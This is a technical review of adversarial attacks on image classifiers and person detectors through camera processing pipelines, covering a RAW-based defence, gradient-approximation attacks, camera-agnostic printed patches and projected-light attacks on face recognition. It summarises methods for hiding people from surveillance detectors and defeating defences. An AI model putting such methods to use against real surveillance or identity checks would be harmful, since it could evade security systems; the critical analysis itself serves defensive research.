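In the main tests, the attacker knew the vision network but not the defence, and computed the perturbation as if the image went straight to the network. The table gives results for PGD with a bound of 4 out of 255. The last column shows the best rival defence, which also processes the image before it reaches the network. For segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, the score is the mean ratio of the overlap between predicted and true regions to their combined area. For detection, the score is mean average precision, which is higher when the network finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

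| Task and images | Network | RAW defence | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 66.2% | 50.1% |
| Segmentation, COCO | DeepLabV3 | 49.6% | 42.3% |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | DeepLabV3 | 36.2% | 27.7% |
| Detection, Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | 60.2% | 47.2% |

Zhang and colleagues used the same F and G for all of these tasks without retraining them. The RAW defence also did best against most other attacks. The exception was DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Against DeepFool, another defence, pixel deflection, kept ResNet-101's accuracy at 76.0 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent for the RAW defence.

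Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how accurate the undefended networks were under these attacks, or how much the defence lowers accuracy on clean images. The DeepFool result suggests that accuracy on clean images is unlikely to be below 72 per cent, since an attack is unlikely to raise it. The ResNet-101 in the 2021 study reached 76.4 per cent, so the defence probably lowers accuracy by no more than four or five percentage points. This rough estimate assumes that the tests included images that the network gets wrong even without an attack.

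The one-step fast method did more damage than PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. At a bound of 4, ResNet-101's accuracy was 58.9 per cent under the fast method and 66.2 per cent under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same reversal with printed photographs, where printing and photography disrupted the many-step attacks most. The high scores in the table are therefore partly due to the attacker working on the wrong system.

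### Whether the RAW format matters

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the RAW image in the middle of the defence with images from later stages of an ISP. The later the stage, the worse the defence worked.

| Intermediate picture | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| After demosaicing | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| After colour balance | 55.4% | 57.9% |
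| After white balance | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| After contrast enhancement | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| After the tone curve | 50.9% | 53.1% |

The C&W attack balances the size of the perturbation against its effect on the classifier. The last row is close to an ordinary RGB-to-RGB denoising network, and it performs about as well as the best rival in the main test. Going all the way back to RAW adds 14 points under PGD, and the step across demosaicing adds the most.

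In a second test, they trained F and G on other data. With RAW images from another real-camera dataset, accuracy under PGD fell only from 66.2 to 64.1 per cent. With synthetic RAW images, which are RGB images rearranged into a Bayer mosaic with added noise, it fell to 47.3 per cent.

These results show that going back to real RAW data helps, but not why. Going back to an earlier stage also makes the defence rebuild more of the picture, and the perturbation could be lost at each rebuilt step. The synthetic data have a similar problem because, when the RAW image is only a rearranged RGB image, F can learn to copy pixel values into the mosaic, including any adversarial pattern. Training on synthetic RAW images that imitate every ISP stage in reverse but leave out realistic sensor noise and lens traces could separate the two explanations.

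The defence works on ImageNet, whose photographs come from many cameras that F was never trained on. This and the similar scores for the two real-camera datasets suggest that the defence doesn't need an accurate model of the camera that took the picture.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients without removing the perturbations that fool the network. It may contain steps with no derivative, such as rounding, or steps that change at random. Gradient descent then fails and the defence looks strong in tests, but an attacker could still find the perturbations by another method.

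In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a way to attack defences that can't be differentiated, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the image through the real defence to get the network's answer, but calculates the gradient through a differentiable imitation. The imitation can be crude, because PGD uses only the sign of each derivative and takes many steps, so it tolerates many errors as long as most of the signs are right. If the defence returns nearly the same picture it received, the attacker can even calculate the gradient as if the defence did nothing. Xie, Wu and colleagues cite this work in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) when they warn that attackers can get around non-differentiable preprocessing.

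The supplement to *All You Need is RAW* reports two tests with attackers who know about the defence. In the first, the attacker has the weights of F and G and calculates gradients through them, but not through S. The second uses BPDA, for which Zhang and colleagues also built a randomised version of the defence. It sends the image through the pipeline a random 0 to 20 times and adds noise to both the RGB and the RAW image each time. The table gives ResNet-101's accuracy, with a bound of 4/255 for the two PGD columns.

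| Version | PGD, defence unknown | PGD through F and G | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G only | – | 1.8% | – |
| F, G and S | 66.2% | 64.0% | 14.3% |
| Randomised | 59.0% | – | 38.9% |

Without S, the defence fails once the attacker can calculate its gradients. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 64.0 per cent accuracy with S that S prevents this. But G still supplies 70 per cent of the final picture, and the attacker can make the classifier misread G's output almost every time. Mixing in S's picture weakens the perturbation from G by 30 per cent, but that alone should not raise accuracy so much, because halving the attack's bound from 4 to 2 raised accuracy without S only from 1.8 to 3.7 per cent. S's version of the picture may also help the classifier, but a more likely explanation is that the attack on the full defence was weak. The drop in accuracy to 14.3 per cent under BPDA supports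 this.

S should also be easy to imitate, because it is a software ISP made of published algorithms. Phan and colleagues had trained proxies for two secret hardware chips and still fooled the classifier more than nine times in ten. An attacker may not need to train a proxy for S, because G also turns RAW images into RGB and already has derivatives. The supplement does not report an attack that uses G's gradients in place of S's.

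Randomisation raised accuracy under BPDA from 14.3 to 38.9 per cent, while the rival defences scored at most 6.4 per cent. It also lowered accuracy under the other attacks by 3 to 7 points and meant running each image through the pipeline ten times on average. The results table in the main paper lists the randomised version's 38.9 per cent beside the higher scores of the version without randomisation under the other attacks, so no single version achieved all the listed results.

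The 38.9 per cent figure probably overstates how well the randomised defence withstands attack. An attacker facing random processing can average the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues did in 2017 for changes of viewpoint and lighting. The supplement argues that randomness makes an accurate proxy hard to build, but it does not describe a test with averaged gradients. Averaging would take a lot of computation, with up to 20 passes per draw, but it would still be possible.

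### A robust classifier behind a lens

Xie and colleagues chose a defence that doesn't hide gradients, based mainly on adversarial training. At every training step, they ran 30 steps of PGD against the current network, with a bound of 16 out of 255, and trained only on the resulting images. For the larger networks, this took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

They also added four denoising blocks inside the network. A block works on the network's features, the intermediate values that its layers compute from the image. In the best version, each feature x_i is replaced by a weighted average over all positions j in the picture,

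y_i = (1/C(x)) · Σⱼ f(x_i, x_j) · x_j,

where f gives similar features a higher weight and C(x) normalises the sum. The block then passes the result through a small trainable layer and adds it to the original features, so that useful detail is not lost.

Under PGD with 10 steps and a bound of 16, the ResNet-152 with these blocks classified 55.7 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 42.6 per cent with 2,000 steps. The same network without the blocks classified 52.5 per cent correctly under the 10-step attack, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training. These figures are more trustworthy than the RAW defence's 66.2 per cent because the attacker had the network's exact gradients and four times the bound.

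Phan and colleagues attacked this network through the Cooke triplet lens and the Mali C71. They displayed perturbed images on a monitor, with the same bound of 16 and 100 steps of PGD, and used a proxy for the path from monitor to finished picture. Up to 58.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They compare this with the 26.6 per cent success rate they attribute to Xie and colleagues' tests. In their published example, the network classified the camera's picture of the original image as a tree frog with 95 per cent confidence, but after the attack it chose acorn with 91 per cent confidence.

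The bound of 16 applied to different things in the two experiments. Xie and colleagues limited the change in the image that enters the network. Phan and colleagues limited the change δ on the monitor. If s is the displayed image and h stands for the lens, the sensor and the ISP together, the network receives h(s + δ) instead of h(s), and the difference

‖h(s + δ) − h(s)‖∞

was larger than 16. Xie and colleagues had made no claim about perturbations of that size. Phan and colleagues say so themselves, and write that their result does not disqualify the robust network.

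Other differences may have contributed to the 58.2 per cent. Phan and colleagues mention only the published pretrained network here, not any fine-tuning. If they did not fine-tune it on ISP outputs, as they did the classifier in their main experiments, the unfamiliar look of the pictures may by itself have made the network easier to fool. Attacking the camera's pictures digitally, with the change at the network's input limited to 16, would serve as a control.

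The result still matters for robust networks used behind a camera. A robustness figure for a bound of 16 does not cover a poster or screen whose pattern stays within 16 in the attacker's file, because the ISP can amplify the pattern. The manufacturer would have to measure how large the pattern can become in the finished picture. Phan and colleagues propose taking the ISP into account when training robust classifiers, and accepting some loss of image quality if that makes the ISP amplify perturbations less.

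### How a pipeline enlarges a displayed pattern

An ordinary tone curve enlarges RAW perturbations in dark areas, but it cannot explain why a pattern on a monitor would grow. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1, a typical monitor emits light in proportion to about v^2.2. The camera's curve, r^(1/2.2), where r is the RAW value, reverses this and recovers v. The enlargement must therefore have another cause, and there are several possible ones.

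A change in exposure can enlarge the perturbation. If the camera collects twice as much light, a finished value v becomes (2v^2.2)^(1/2.2) ≈ 1.37v, so a change of 16 becomes about 22. The picture gets brighter by the same factor, so the pattern's contrast stays the same, but the bound applies to absolute changes. Sharpening can also enlarge the perturbation. With κ = 0.5, unsharp masking can multiply fine patterns by up to 1.5 and turn 16 into 24. Local tone mapping can add to this wherever it raises contrast. These numbers are invented, since Phan and colleagues do not break the enlargement down by stage.

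The bound limits only the largest change, so a pattern can also shrink on average and still exceed the bound. If the lens weakens most of a pattern and the ISP amplifies what is left in a few places, the total change may fall even though the maximum exceeds 16.

### The same pipeline with and without the attacker's knowledge

The RAW defence provides a fairly clean comparison, because Zhang and colleagues also tested F and G alone against attackers who ignored them, using the same networks and type of attack. Under the fast method with a bound of 2, ResNet-101 classified 65.4 per cent of images correctly when the attacker ignored F and G, and 12.0 per cent when the attacker calculated gradients through them. Under C&W, accuracy fell from 71.1 to 4.9 per cent. Phan and colleagues' experiment with displayed images fits this pattern, since almost none of their attacks reached the chosen class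 until they modelled the camera.

Knowing about a stage helps an attacker most when the stage removes part of a pattern. An attacker who has modelled such a stage, such as the bilateral filter, switches to coarser patterns. Stages that enlarge a pattern can help even an attacker who doesn't know about them.

| Stage | Pattern computed without the stage | Pattern computed through the stage |
|---|---|---|
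| Lens blur, denoising | loses fine detail and often fails | is coarser and mostly survives |
| Tone curve on RAW data | grows in dark areas, shrinks in bright ones | can rely more on dark areas |
| Sharpening, local contrast | grows wherever it happens to match | can concentrate on detail that the stage boosts |
| White-balance gains above 1 | grows in the affected colours | can favour those colours |

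The table describes tendencies, and individual chips can depart from them. For example, the Mali C71 suppressed a perturbation in a black area, contrary to the usual effect of a tone curve. Strong noise reduction in the shadows could explain this.

The RAW defence is also weaker evidence about real cameras than its name suggests. Its first step is F, a network that estimates a RAW image from a finished one, which no ordinary camera does. The choice of ISP after F hardly affected accuracy, which was 64.3 per cent with S alone and 65.4 per cent with G alone under the fast method with a bound of 2. F may well have removed most of the perturbation before either ISP received the image, but a pattern on a poster or a monitor reaches a camera's ISP without passing through F.

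An attacker who targets a camera they have never seen has the informed attacker's advantage for the stages that camera shares with the modelled one, provided the settings are also similar. An unfamiliar denoiser weakens the attack in the same way as a defence the attacker did not know about, such as the bilateral filter in the 2021 study. Unfamiliar sharpening or a higher gain may happen to strengthen the attack. These differences affect coarse, high-contrast patterns least.

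## Patches tested on six unmodelled cameras, 2024 and after

Printed patches usually consist of large, high-contrast shapes. Wei, Wang and colleagues designed such a patch in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024) to hide people from a detector, a network that draws a box around each person it finds. They photographed the patch with two cameras and four phones. Although they had used no images from these devices to compute it, the detector missed the person carrying it in 90 to 100 per cent of the photographs, depending on the device.

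In the 2021 study, faint RAW perturbations made for one ISP caused errors through another only about a quarter of the time. Wei and colleagues reached much higher rates without exploiting shared demosaicing, which their camera model leaves out.

### One proxy for many settings

Phan and colleagues had trained each ISP proxy to copy one chip, using thousands of images run through it. Wei and colleagues needed no access to any of the six cameras for their attack, the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP). Their proxy is a U-Net that imitates a software ISP with adjustable settings. It takes a picture and six numbers that represent the settings, together called Θ, and returns the picture as the software would render it. The network combines the six numbers, scaled to the range 0 to 1, with the image features in the half that shrinks the picture.

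Wei and colleagues made 2,270 training pairs by running photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, through an open-source simulator called fast-openISP. Each pair contains a picture before and after processing. Training minimised the difference between the proxy's picture and the simulator's. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an attack on face recognition by an overlapping team, appears to use the same proxy. Its supplement gives the range of each setting in the simulator's units.

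| Setting | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | overall brightness and contrast | 64 to 256 |
| Hue and saturation | shade and strength of colours | 64 to 256 |
| Gamma | the tone curve | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Colour-correction matrix | conversion between colour spaces | 512 to 1,024 |
| Spatial filtering | smoothing over neighbouring pixels | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Non-local means | denoising by averaging similar areas | 1 to 32 |

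Some of these ranges are wide. If the simulator raises brightness (scaled from 0 to 1) to the power gamma, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.76 at one end of the gamma range and 0.25 at the other. Few manufacturers would ship a camera at either extreme. But the simulator's colour correction has only one adjustable number instead of nine.

None of the six settings concerns demosaicing. The proxy described by Liu and colleagues takes and returns RGB pictures, so it never handles a colour mosaic. The simulator has a demosaicing module and normally starts from a Bayer array, according to the *fast-openISP* documentation, but a camera has already demosaiced the COCO photographs. Even if Wei and colleagues first rearranged them into mosaics, the proxy could only have learned demosaicing as a fixed step.

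Demosaicing hardly alters a patch whose shapes each cover many sensor pixels, although colour, tone and smoothing still change it. An attacker using such a patch can therefore ignore this stage, whatever method a camera uses, and CAP's success on six cameras is no evidence that modelling demosaicing helps. Wei and colleagues did not test perturbations at the scale of single pixels, so it remains unknown whether shared demosaicing helps those.

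The proxy also has no settings for white balance, sharpening, local tone mapping or compression. Wei and colleagues say they also did not simulate exposure time, aperture or sensitivity to light (ISO). Exposure time and ISO can affect the ISP's output even within one model of phone. *ParamISP* (2024), a paper on learned ISPs, illustrates this with two pictures from a Samsung Galaxy S22, one of the phones in the CAP test.

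### A game between the patch and the camera settings

The attacker doesn't know which settings the unseen camera will have. CAP deals with this by preparing for the settings that harm the patch most. Let P be the patch, f the ISP proxy, g the detector, x a photograph of people and y the correct boxes. Writing x ⊕ f(P, Θ) for the photograph with the processed patch pasted onto each person, CAP looks for the patch that solves

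max_P min_Θ L(g(x ⊕ f(P, Θ)), y),

where the loss L is large when the detector's output differs from the correct boxes. The computation alternates between two phases:

1. Keep the settings Θ fixed and change the patch for 20 steps to raise the loss, so that the detector misses more people.
2. Keep the patch fixed and change the settings for 20 steps to lower the loss, so that the detector finds them again.

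Both phases use gradients through the proxy. Wei and colleagues call the second player a defender, although no real camera adjusts itself to defeat a patch. The defender is a search for camera settings that are difficult for the patch, and it adjusts only six numbers.

CAP otherwise follows earlier patch attacks. It varies the size and angle of the patch during training and includes a non-printability score, a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The patch is 300×300 pixels.

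In the simulation, the proxy processes only the patch, which Wei and colleagues then paste into an unprocessed photograph, whereas a real camera processes the patch, the person and the background together. The defender can therefore make the patch paler without reducing the contrast of the clothes around it, which a camera with one tone curve for the whole picture would not do. The proxy also smooths the patch before it is shrunk to fit the photograph, so the filters remove finer detail, relative to the whole patch, than they would from a small patch in a distant scene. These simplifications could make the game harder than reality in some ways and easier in others.

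### Results on the six cameras

Wei and colleagues tested two earlier patches alongside their own. AdvPatch comes from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), an early work on hiding people from detectors with a printed pattern. T-SEA, which Hao Huang and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to transfer between detectors, and its training randomly cuts out parts of the patch. Neither method models the camera. All tests used the YOLOv5 detector, which Wei and colleagues had trained further on pedestrian photographs.

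One participant carried each patch in turn, and another stood nearby without one. Every camera took five photographs of every patch in each of four sessions, so each patch has 20 photographs per camera and 120 in total. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of people detected without the patch who are missed with it. The table gives the ASR in per cent and includes two reduced versions of CAP, one without the ISP proxy and one in which the proxy's settings vary at random instead of being chosen to counter the patch.

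| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| CAP, no proxy | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| CAP, random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| CAP, full game | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

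The version of CAP without a proxy contains no model of a camera, yet it still hides the person in 70 per cent of photographs, 52.5 percentage points more than AdvPatch. The full game adds another 25.8 points. About two thirds of CAP's lead over AdvPatch therefore does not come from simulating an ISP.

Part of this lead may come from the choice of detector. Thys and colleagues designed AdvPatch to attack an older network, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, notes that early evaluations of this kind mostly used YOLOv2. Wei and colleagues do not state whether they computed AdvPatch afresh for YOLOv5. If they used the published pattern, its low rates partly reflect how badly a patch transfers from one network to another. Their digital tests also suggest this. The detector's average precision was 85.0 per cent when nobody wore a patch, and without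 any ISP, AdvPatch lowered it to 67.7 per cent and CAP without a proxy lowered it to 52.8.

T-SEA's result depends on what counts as hiding a person. In the digital tests, T-SEA reduced average precision to 21.2 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent under the full CAP. But average precision falls when the detector draws misplaced boxes as well as when it misses people, and Wei and colleagues found that T-SEA often made the detector draw several boxes on one person. In the photographs, they counted the attack as a failure if the detector found the person at all, even with a box around half the body. That rule makes sense for an attack meant to make someone disappear, but a system that counts people could still get the wrong number from a T-SEA picture.

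CAP did much better in photographs than in the digital test, where its ASR without a simulated ISP was only 54.4 per cent, even though printing and photographing a pattern normally weakens it. The most likely explanation is that a box needed a confidence of only 0.001 to count as a detection in the digital test, but 0.25 in the photographs. A patch that lowers the detector's confidence in a person to 0.1 would therefore succeed only in the photographs. The digital test also used 855 people in 288 varied pictures, and many of them may have been harder to hide than the one cooperative participant in the photographs.

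### Why random settings did not help

Adding the proxy with random settings lowered the mean ASR from 70.0 to 68.3 per cent, a difference of two photographs in 120. Over all the photographs, the version with the proxy did better on the Sony and the iPhone and worse on the other four cameras. Wei and colleagues write that it did better than the version without a proxy, but they base that on a set of example pictures.

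With random settings, the attacker maximises the average loss, E_Θ[L], so a setting that defeats the patch has little influence if it comes up rarely. In the game, the attacker maximises the loss under the setting found so far that is worst for the patch. Suppose there are ten equally common settings. One patch hides people 90 per cent of the time under nine settings and 10 per cent under the tenth, for an average of 82 per cent. Another hides them 80 per cent of the time under all ten. Training with random settings would select the first patch because its average is higher, whereas the game would select the second because its worst result is better.

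This alone cannot explain CAP's gain. On cameras spread evenly over the ten settings, the first patch would still be slightly better. The game could raise the average over six real cameras by 27 points only if those cameras resembled the difficult settings or if the game improved the patch in some other way.

The full game seems to produce a stronger patch in general. The digital tests include pictures that went through no simulated ISP, which is the condition the version without a proxy was trained for. On those pictures, average precision was 52.8 per cent under that version, 45.5 under the one with random settings and 37.7 under the full game. A patch that was only more tolerant of cameras should have no advantage there. Once a patch hides most people under ordinary conditions, the loss may give little indication of how to improve it, whereas the defender keeps finding conditions under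 which it still fails. A control could test this explanation by letting the defender vary something unrelated to cameras, such as a pattern of creases in the patch.

Random settings helped by about 7 points in those digital tests, but the gain disappeared in the photographs. Perhaps the wide random ranges prepared the patch for changes that none of the six cameras makes. The result may also be due to chance in training, because two runs of the same optimisation can produce patches of different strength, and Wei and colleagues photographed only one patch for each of the table's six rows. The full patch beat both reduced versions on every camera, so it is probably the best of these three printed patterns, but it would take several patches per version to show how much of its lead comes from the method.

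Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also had disappointing results with random variation. They computed patches to hide cars from a detector that works on aerial images, and added simulated weather during training to make the patches more robust. The simulated weather didn't necessarily help and could interfere with forming an effective pattern. In their tests, strips around the car worked best digitally, but a patch on the roof worked better in reality.

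### Whether ISPs weaken a patch

Wei and colleagues justify the game by arguing that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks, and they cite the RAW-based defence by Zhang, Dong and Heide. Their own digital measurements mostly show the opposite. They applied four simulated ISPs with different settings to pictures with either random noise or one of eight kinds of adversarial patch. In 35 of the 36 combinations, ASR was higher with the simulated ISP than without it. The table gives some of the rates in per cent.

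| Patch | No ISP | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| AdvPatch | 19.7 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| T-SEA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| CAP, full game | 54.4 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

The increase for random noise suggests that the simulated ISPs make people harder to detect whether or not the patch is adversarial. How much this inflates the other rates depends on whether the pictures without a patch went through the same ISP, which Wei and colleagues do not specify. ASR compares detections with and without the patch, so if those pictures did not go through the ISP, the rate includes people whom the detector missed because of the ISP alone.

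General damage probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate rose by an average of 4.0 points across the four ISPs for random noise, but by 10.3 for AdvPatch and 11.6 for CAP. Some settings may strengthen a patch by raising its contrast, just as a tone curve can enlarge a faint perturbation. The results for average precision are more mixed, and T-SEA is the only patch that had less effect on it under all four ISPs.

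The game requires only that some ISP settings weaken patches, not that ISPs do so in general, because the defender will look for those settings. The four ISPs in the table were chosen to illustrate different renderings, so they don't show how low the rate can go. The physical tests can't fill this gap, because every photograph went through some ISP and there is no version of the scene without one to compare it with.

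### Twenty photographs per camera

With only 20 photographs per camera, the differences between CAP's rates are weak evidence that it works better on some cameras than on others. An ASR of 95 per cent is 19 photographs out of 20, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 76 to 99 per cent. The interval for the Redmi's 18 out of 20 is about 70 to 97 per cent. CAP could therefore be equally effective on all six cameras, though its failure rate on one of them could also be as high as a quarter.

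These intervals are too narrow because they treat each photograph as an independent trial. Five photographs from one session share the light, the background and probably much of the pose. If the patch works in one, it will tend to work in the others, so 20 photographs give less information than 20 taken on separate occasions.

The small numbers also weaken the claim that other patches are unstable across cameras. The version of CAP without a proxy ranged from 55 per cent on the Sony to 85 per cent on the Huawei. By a chi-squared test on the reported counts, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in three if the true rate were the same on every camera. For AdvPatch, which ranged from 0 to 35 per cent, the figure is about one in eleven. The camera may still have an effect, but these totals don't establish one.

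The example pictures are more suggestive, because Wei and colleagues photographed the same scene with different cameras. In one set, AdvPatch hid the person from the detector only in the Samsung photograph. In another, which used the patch made without a proxy, the detector's confidence that it had found a person was 0.92 in the Redmi photograph but below 0.25 in the iPhone photograph. Over all 20 photographs, however, that patch worked better on the Redmi than on the iPhone. Comparing the cameras scene by scene over the whole experiment would be a much more sensitive test than comparing their totals.

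CAP's rates are not broken down by distance or viewing angle, which adds further uncertainty. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested AdvPatch and newer patches on life-like cut-outs of people and found that their effect generally weakened with distance and at steep angles. Even without a patch, the cut-outs were harder to detect at a distance. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that a finite set of photographs is a poor basis for judging a patch, and proposes testing one fixed patch under controlled changes of view in a digital reconstruction of a real scene.

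The attacker also knew the detector. Wei and colleagues computed CAP with YOLOv5's gradients and tested it on YOLOv5, so only the camera was unfamiliar. Someone attacking a surveillance system would usually know neither the camera nor the detector. The slides for Wei and colleagues' conference talk list future work on detectors that the attacker cannot inspect, industrial and surveillance cameras, and a simulated lens.

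### Defences, and patches that anticipate them

Wei and colleagues tried three defences on the photographs. The first compresses each picture as a JPEG before detection. The second, Segment and Complete (SAC), uses a U-Net to find a patch's pixels and then removes them (*Revisiting Adversarial Patch*, 2025). The third is adversarial training. For this they trained three detectors, one for each version of CAP, on pictures of people with patches. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

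| Defence | CAP, full game | CAP, no proxy | CAP, random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| JPEG compression | 93.3 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| SAC | 95.8 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Training on "full game" patch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Training on "no proxy" patch | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Training on "random settings" patch | 10.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

JPEG compression made the two reduced versions far more effective and shrank the full game's lead over the version without a proxy from 25.8 points to 2.5. On clean digital pictures, compression lowered the detector's average precision only from 85.0 to 84.7 per cent. In many of the photographs where the reduced versions failed, the detector may have only just detected the person, with a confidence slightly above 0.25, so that a slight loss of detail was enough to hide them. If so, the game could give CAP little advantage on cameras that compress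 heavily.

SAC did not change any of the three rates, probably because it did not detect the printed patches. In the digital tests it had raised average precision, from 37.7 to 46.0 per cent for the full game, so it can detect some of these patches when they are pasted into a picture.

Adversarial training reduced the full attack's success rate to between 0 and 10.8 per cent in every combination, even when the detector had trained on a different version of the patch. It lowered average precision on clean pictures by at most one point. But the three versions came from the same procedure and targeted the same original detector, so the detector may respond to them similarly. Protection against a different version is therefore weaker evidence than protection against an unrelated patch would be.

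An attacker who knows about the defence would also replace the old patch, and could compute a new one by running the game again with the trained detector in place of the original. Wei and colleagues report no such test. The omission can matter a great deal, since the RAW-based defence that inspired theirs lost its accuracy once the attacker computed gradients through it. Adversarial training usually holds up better. Xie and colleagues' classifier kept more than half its accuracy against attacks on its own gradients, but it was trained on newly computed perturbations at every step. A detector trained to recognise three finished patches may not have the same general resistance.

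The digital results suggest that the detector learned to recognise the patch. After adversarial training, average precision was 91.6 to 96.3 per cent on people with patches, compared with about 84 on people without, so the patch made people easier to detect. In training it always appeared on a person, and the detector may have learned to treat it as evidence of one. If so, an attacker might create false detections by hanging the patch on a wall, or avoid detection with a pattern that looks different. Photographs of the patch with nobody behind it would test the first possibility, and a patch computed for the trained detector would test the second.

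### Projected faces and the search for a replication

Liu and colleagues used the simulated camera for another kind of attack, which projects a computed pattern onto the attacker's face. The pattern is meant to make a face recognition system identify the attacker as someone else. Unlike a mask, the projected light can change from one target to the next and leaves the face uncovered, which matters for systems that check whether a live person is present.

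Projected colours mix with daylight and skin colour, so Liu and colleagues calculate the visible result from four curves over wavelength: the projector's light, sunlight, the skin's reflectance, and the standard functions that convert a spectrum into colour values. Those functions describe an average human observer, whereas each camera has its own filters. The ISP proxy then varies the colours and smooths the picture, which may cover some of this difference. In their supplement, they cite 50 physical tests as confirmation that errors in aligning the projection are negligible, but those tests don't show how the attack transfers between cameras.

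Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, also attack face recognition with projected light, but adapt the attack to the devices in use. An attacker can do this with the target camera or another of the same model. CAP and ProjAttacker are meant for attackers without access to either.

The preprint *Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks* describes the same game between a patch and the settings of an ISP proxy, tested on two cameras and four phones. Its method and hardware match those of CAP, which suggests that it continues that work. If so, it is not independent confirmation. Other authors have cited CAP without repeating its test. Woo and Lee cite it on how the camera affects a patch's stability, and *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evading deepfake detectors, lists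 it with ProjAttacker among attacks that simulate the ISP. No independent replication of the six-camera experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) has the closest later measurement. It compares pixel values in photographs of an unchanged object, taken every 30 seconds in a controlled room with an iPhone 16, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. Most pixels changed from one picture to the next. In one pair from a single camera, about 72 per cent of them differed, and the largest change was 96, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Some of the variation that Wei and colleagues attribute to the choice of camera might therefore also appear between repeated shots with one device. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to photograph each scene several times with every camera and compare the spread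 within cameras with the spread between them.

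## Where the assumption of shared stages breaks down

An attacker who relies on shared stages assumes that an unfamiliar camera has a Bayer sensor, takes one exposure per picture and demosaics it with a conventional algorithm. Many cameras in cars and phones differ on at least one of these points. Cameras can also differ earlier, at the lens. In the 2021 study, swapping one lens for another stopped more than half of the attacks.

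### Other colour filters, and processing on the sensor chip

Kühr and colleagues divide a vehicle's camera system into four layers: the physical world, the sensor with its lens, the ISP, and the applications that use the picture. Of the 42 security papers they reviewed, only five concern the ISP. None of the attacks explicitly targets the processing that many sensor chips do before outputting data. An attacker who alters the RAW file does so after this processing, but a perturbation shown on a poster or monitor goes through it, and a proxy trained on RAW files doesn't model it.

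The colour filters also vary. Some car cameras replace the two green filters in each block with clear ones (RCCB), which let in more light. A clear pixel measures roughly the sum of red, green and blue light, so the ISP calculates green as G = C − R − B. Suppose an attacker adds 8 to every red reading in a RAW file. Red rises by 8 on both Bayer and RCCB cameras, but on the RCCB camera green also falls by 8. If the attacker adds 8 to the blue readings as well, green falls by 16. The perturbation can therefore be stronger on the RCCB camera, but its colour differs from the one the attacker computed. Subtraction also combines the noise of three readings, so the ISP may smooth colours more heavily and remove fine patterns that a Bayer camera would keep.

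Another automotive layout has one red pixel and three clear ones (RCCC). It does not separate green from blue, so a printed patch loses any contrast between a green and a blue that the sensor records as equally bright. Kühr and colleagues also show a layout with red, yellow and cyan filters. A yellow filter passes both red and green light, so a camera with yellow filters in place of green ones also has to calculate green, whether its fourth filter is cyan or blue.

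Some phone sensors keep the Bayer colours but arrange them in larger blocks. In *LatentBurst*, Baek, Duong and colleagues (2026) work with hexadeca-Bayer sensors, where each colour covers a block of 4×4 pixels. Colours are harder to interpolate there because blocks of the same colour are further apart. In a row that contains red, four pixels of another colour separate neighbouring red blocks, compared with a single pixel in the ordinary Bayer pattern.

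The RAW pattern in the first demosaicing example added 8 at every red site of an RGGB mosaic and subtracted 8 at every blue site, which produced a uniform colour shift. If the attacker writes the same numbers into the data of a hexadeca-Bayer sensor, each 4×4 block receives four values of +8, four of −8 and eight zeros. The pattern disappears if the camera averages each block into one reading, but some of it may remain as fine texture if the camera interpolates at full resolution. Averaging also cancels the pattern on sensors with four-pixel blocks, since each 2×2 block receives one +8, one −8 and two zeros.

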